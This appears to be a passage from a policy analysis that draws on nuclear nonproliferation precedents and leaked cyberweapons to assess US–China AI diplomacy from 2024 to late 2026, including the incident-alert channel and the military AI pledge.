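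In a study of how to deter states from letting terrorists obtain nuclear weapons, Levi distinguishes authorised transfers from security breaches. They need different remedies, because threats may discourage a deliberate transfer, but a government that expects punishment for a theft has a reason to conceal it when its rivals most need to know. For AI, theft and careless publication look much more likely than deliberate transfer, and a group with access to a good open model would gain little from a sponsor's help unless the sponsor had something considerably better.

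### Weapons that change hands

States have often armed a partner and later faced the same weapons in the hands of an enemy. From 1986 the United States gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. After the war the CIA tried to buy them back, but about 600 were still missing in 1996. Islamic State captured some 2,300 American-made Humvees when Iraqi troops abandoned Mosul in 2014. It also obtained weapons that the United States had bought in eastern Europe for Syrian rebels. Investigators found that one anti-tank weapon had reached the group within two months of leaving the factory.

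Physical weapons wear out. A Stinger's battery runs down, and a Humvee needs parts that its new owner may not be able to get. A missing weapon is also obvious, whereas the owner of copied software may not notice the theft because the original is still there. One stolen copy can then supply any number of attackers.

The closest precedent for AI is a hacking tool that the NSA had kept within a small circle and used for years to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Someone obtained the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used it to spread. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that got out of control and cost companies around the world perhaps $10 billion. Withholding the tool had failed, but the NSA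 had warned Microsoft before the leak, so a repair that protected people was available by the time the tool appeared.

### What carries over to AI

Ding's distinction applies fairly directly to AI. A company can describe in a published paper how it screens requests for help with pathogens, and a Chinese developer can build its own version, much as Soviet engineers could with a basic lock. But adapting the screen to work reliably on another company's model may take weeks of joint testing with access to that model, and both sides would learn more than they intended to share. The two countries' AI researchers start from a better position than their weapons scientists did in 1994. They read each other's papers and attend the same conferences, and many have worked at the same companies. Washington and Beijing are making such contacts harder, which will matter most if they one day want to share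 something complex.

A version of Resolution 1540 for AI would also be feasible. It could oblige every state to punish the theft of dangerous model weights and set minimum security standards for them, without requiring rivals to share technology. This would require much less of states than the AI treaties that advocates of joint restriction propose. Like the original, it would depend on each state for enforcement, and the companies with the weakest security might be in the states least able to enforce it.

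Open models have no good equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon. A thief cannot easily remove a PAL and still have a working weapon, whereas the safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. Collusion is also harder with AI. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and years of work, so the superpowers had only a few determined holdouts to coerce. As the cost of matching a given AI model falls, the number of possible holdouts grows every year, and many of them are companies with no army or alliance to worry about.

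The worry that a rival will gain more from cooperation is also a bigger obstacle now. American help made Russian uranium safer without improving Russia's missiles, and in the 1990s Washington hardly saw Russia as a competitor. AI safety methods are harder to separate from methods that make AI more capable, and China is the main competitor. The exchange between American and Chinese laboratories is therefore a better guide than the larger programme in Russia, and it ended over accusations of theft similar to those American agencies now make about distillation. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) judged that nuclear cooperation could still improve American security during a wider competition, but it expected few opportunities with Russia or China and advised officials to be ready for them.

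Governments that expect cooperation to be brief can choose projects whose benefits will outlast it. Thieves would have to enrich the uranium that Russia diluted before they could use it in a bomb, and the radioactive sources removed before the Beijing Olympics are still gone. The ransomware channel, by contrast, was useless once it closed. In AI, a flaw that both sides have repaired stays repaired after they stop talking. Joint monitoring of attackers ends with the talks, so it needs to be run by institutions that can keep working through a scandal. After the Cox report, civilian institutes kept working when the weapons laboratories could not, and each country's computer emergency teams might do the same.

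## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not agreed on anything as lasting as the dilution of Russia's uranium. American and Chinese officials have described some of their meetings differently, so the table separates what was announced, what both governments confirmed and what has started.

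| Meeting | What officials announced | What both governments confirmed | What had started by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI | The meeting itself | One meeting, no second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The principle | No means of checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (US only) | A government dialogue on AI | No sign of the protocol |
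| New York, September 2026 | Alerts about serious AI incidents (US proposal) | Talks that included AI | A first session of the dialogue, by China's count |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both | No sign that the channel is open |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (US only) | No shared wording on military AI | No explanation of how the pledge would work |

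### Geneva and the two-year gap

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and complained about its misuse, including by the Chinese government. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America, objected to American restrictions on technology. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

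In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. They gave up little by making it, because neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision and neither had to accept inspections.

Officials then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, and neither government has fully explained why. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A new American administration took office in January 2025, and by April the two countries had imposed tariffs of more than 100% on each other. American export controls on chips were probably an obstacle throughout. Washington would not bargain over them, and Beijing had little reason to discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to slow China's AI industry.

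### From a protocol to a channel

Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors in Beijing in May 2026, but the two countries never announced it jointly. The Chinese foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up a dialogue, but gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could cover almost any safety problem.

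Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. Ahead of the September summit, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This was the most concrete American plan on misuse, and it resembled the exchange of attack data that Chan had proposed.

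Bessent made a narrower proposal when he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese account did not address the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

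Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House announced a channel for AI incidents the next day, and Beijing confirmed it the day after that. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences. They establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, schedule the next exchange for November and promise the incident channel. They don't define an incident, name the officials who would report one or set a deadline for a response.

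Trump gave mixed signals about how much he wanted from the talks. Hours before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. But *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account, he told Xi the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on AI. The governments also differed on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's list still calls it AI.

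### Shenzhen and the military pledge

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerts, which suggests it was not yet working. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

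In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the risks of AI needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI development (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). He rejected global AI regulation that day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

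Bessent announced the military pledge on American television a day later. AsiaOne quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which leaves governments free to automate smaller ones, such as shooting down a drone. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would count as involved, even though such a quick review may not prevent mistakes.

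The Chinese accounts do not contain this pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning armed forces. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language account adds that Trump listed superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither account mentions the incident channel or a November session of the AI dialogue. Bessent may have described a private understanding accurately, but China has not made a public commitment to it like the one it made to the nuclear principle in Lima.

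*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may also have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.

### What an incident channel could do

A channel would be most useful when one government suspects the other of an attack that a criminal group carried out. Suppose American officials trace an attack on a power company to computers in China, and think the Chinese government and a criminal group are equally likely to be responsible. A denial from Beijing would be of little use as evidence, because a guilty government would deny it too. Server records would be better evidence. If an innocent government would send convincing records 80% of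 the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20% of the time, receiving them lowers the chance that Beijing was responsible from 50% to 20%.

If no records arrive, the same reasoning raises the chance to 80%. A channel that nobody answers could therefore make a crisis worse. China has declined such calls before. In February 2023, it refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

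Washington and Beijing also agreed in 2015 to a cybercrime hotline and a dialogue between ministers, which met three times before the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another, which met once, in October 2017. Having the hotline was not enough to keep officials using it once relations worsened.

The new channel would probably not cover most of the misuse that investigators have documented. A threshold of "national security events" would include an attack on a power grid, but it would exclude most ransomware cases and perhaps the disruption of the European Commission's payroll. The patterns that Chan wants the two countries to compare come mostly from smaller incidents. However, a high threshold would mean fewer alerts, and officials would be more likely to take each one seriously.

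### Whether the agenda moved away from non-state groups

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made non-state actors the subject of his May announcement, but they don't appear in the September agreement or in the reports of his November speech and interview. In November he described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is a problem between governments. The military pledge also concerns governments, since no insurgent group would consider itself bound by it.

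Chinese officials kept a broader version of the idea. Xi proposed in September that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Foreign Minister Wang Yi later presented this as something the leaders had agreed, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The phrase covers terrorists, but it could equally cover American spying or a company's misuse of personal data.

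In 2024 officials discussed AI mainly as a matter between states, and by November 2026 they were doing so again, so May 2026 looks like the exception. Fear of attackers still influences policy, but each government has acted on it mainly through its own rules. China cited non-state actors when it proposed its export controls in October, and Washington did much to restrict access to Mythos.

Testing practices are the agenda item most likely to bring the talks back to non-state misuse. If officials compare how they test whether a model can help someone attack a hospital or make a pathogen, they will be working on that problem even if they call it something else. Bessent said only that he expected an exchange on testing practices.

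### What either side has given up

Neither government appears to have shared a capability or given up an advantage through these talks. Washington excluded chip controls in September and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American accusations of distillation came less than two weeks before the Manhattan talks. China proposed its own AI export controls in October. The two sides did agree on tariff cuts and longer trade truces, but these measures would have made sense without AI.

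The United States and China give up so little by agreeing to a channel that their agreement is weak evidence of how much either fears attackers. In the restriction game, a state that expected 2 units of harm from attackers and a state that expected 5 would both agree to one, because agreeing does not stop either from releasing its models. A better test would be whether a government gives up something valuable, for example by telling its rival about a flaw that its own intelligence services were still using. Neither government has announced doing anything like this.

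The absence of such acts is only weak evidence that the threat does not matter to the two governments. Governments rarely make large concessions in the first six months of a negotiation, and intelligence agencies may exchange warnings secretly. But if the shared danger already outweighed their rivalry, the two sides should have managed to agree on at least a definition of an incident.

### Why the talks began

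The most obvious explanation for the timing is Mythos, a model Anthropic announced five weeks before the Beijing summit. It alarmed banks, which may help explain why a treasury secretary was leading talks on AI. On the eve of the summit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. But some Chinese experts wanted talks before Mythos. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the government dialogue in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Fear of attackers should also have led American officials to take a firmer position on misuse as open models improved over the summer, but they said less about it.

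Bessent's own explanation, that China entered talks because the United States was ahead, does not by itself explain the timing, since American companies were also ahead in 2025, when there were no talks. Mythos may have made the lead look larger or more threatening to Beijing, in which case the two explanations are hard to separate.

China may also have hoped to limit American controls. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Beijing as facing economic difficulties at home and wanting to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The AI talks developed within the trade consultations, under the same vice premier, which fits this account. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing and incident reports but warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models,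 cloud services or scientific exchange. However, Beijing accepted the dialogue after Washington had ruled out any discussion of chips, so either it expects to raise them later or it sees some value in the talks themselves.

A modest agreement suits domestic politics in both countries. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax earlier in September, and a communication channel requires no new rules for American companies. It also lets Xi appear responsible without restricting Chinese companies. Every AI announcement of 2026 came at a leaders' meeting or within days of one, when both governments needed results to present.

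Mythos is probably why Washington asked in May for a protocol on non-state actors. The summits and the trade truce explain more of what happened afterwards than Mythos does. If so, the non-state threat gave the two states a reason to start talking, but so far not a strong enough reason for either to change what it withholds.

### Too much distrust or too few officials

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals after the Beijing summit and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. This assessment has held up fairly well. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

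Supporters value the process more than the results so far. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the May meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, described the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the Lima principle by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed controls for AI in nuclear command systems.

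Weak bureaucracies, more than distrust, may explain some of the disappointment. Leaders can agree to a channel quickly, but officials then have to define what counts as an incident, choose who answers at night and decide what secret information they may pass on. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of the National Security Council, which would normally coordinate this work. In China, the foreign ministry led the Geneva talks, the commerce ministry speaks for the current ones, and other bodies regulate AI companies. Trade negotiators on both sides also had to settle tariffs and rare earths in the same meetings. Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two countries' teams needed to keep pace with communication between their leaders.

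Cooperation on drugs offers some support for this argument. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Chinese and American police had recently solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects. China also agreed to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, an opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. The targets are non-state criminals, and China is restricting useful chemicals because people abroad misuse them. This is close to what advocates of joint restriction want for AI. Police on both sides know their counterparts and have a clear task.

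But cooperation on drugs also shows the importance of an incentive. Fentanyl does far more harm in the United States than in China, so China resembles the distant state in the restriction game, which needs something in return for joining. In late 2025, after Beijing promised to do more about fentanyl, Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over the drug. In return for cooperation on AI, Beijing most wants access to chips, which Washington will not offer. Both sides sent officials from several agencies to the Geneva talks, which still achieved little. More officials would help the two governments carry out what they have agreed, such as the incident channel, but would help less in deciding whether to restrict open models, because that requires someone to give something up.

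### Agreements among more countries

Wider declarations discuss misuse more openly when their remedies are vague. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of intentional misuse of advanced AI, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but required no specific action. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding American resolution, co-sponsored by China among others, that also mentioned malicious use. The latest proposals concentrate on oversight. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious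 incidents, but sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Those measures could expose a developer with poor safeguards, but would not by themselves stop it from publishing a dangerous model. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, so for now these efforts are more likely to bind middle powers than the United States and China, whose models matter most.
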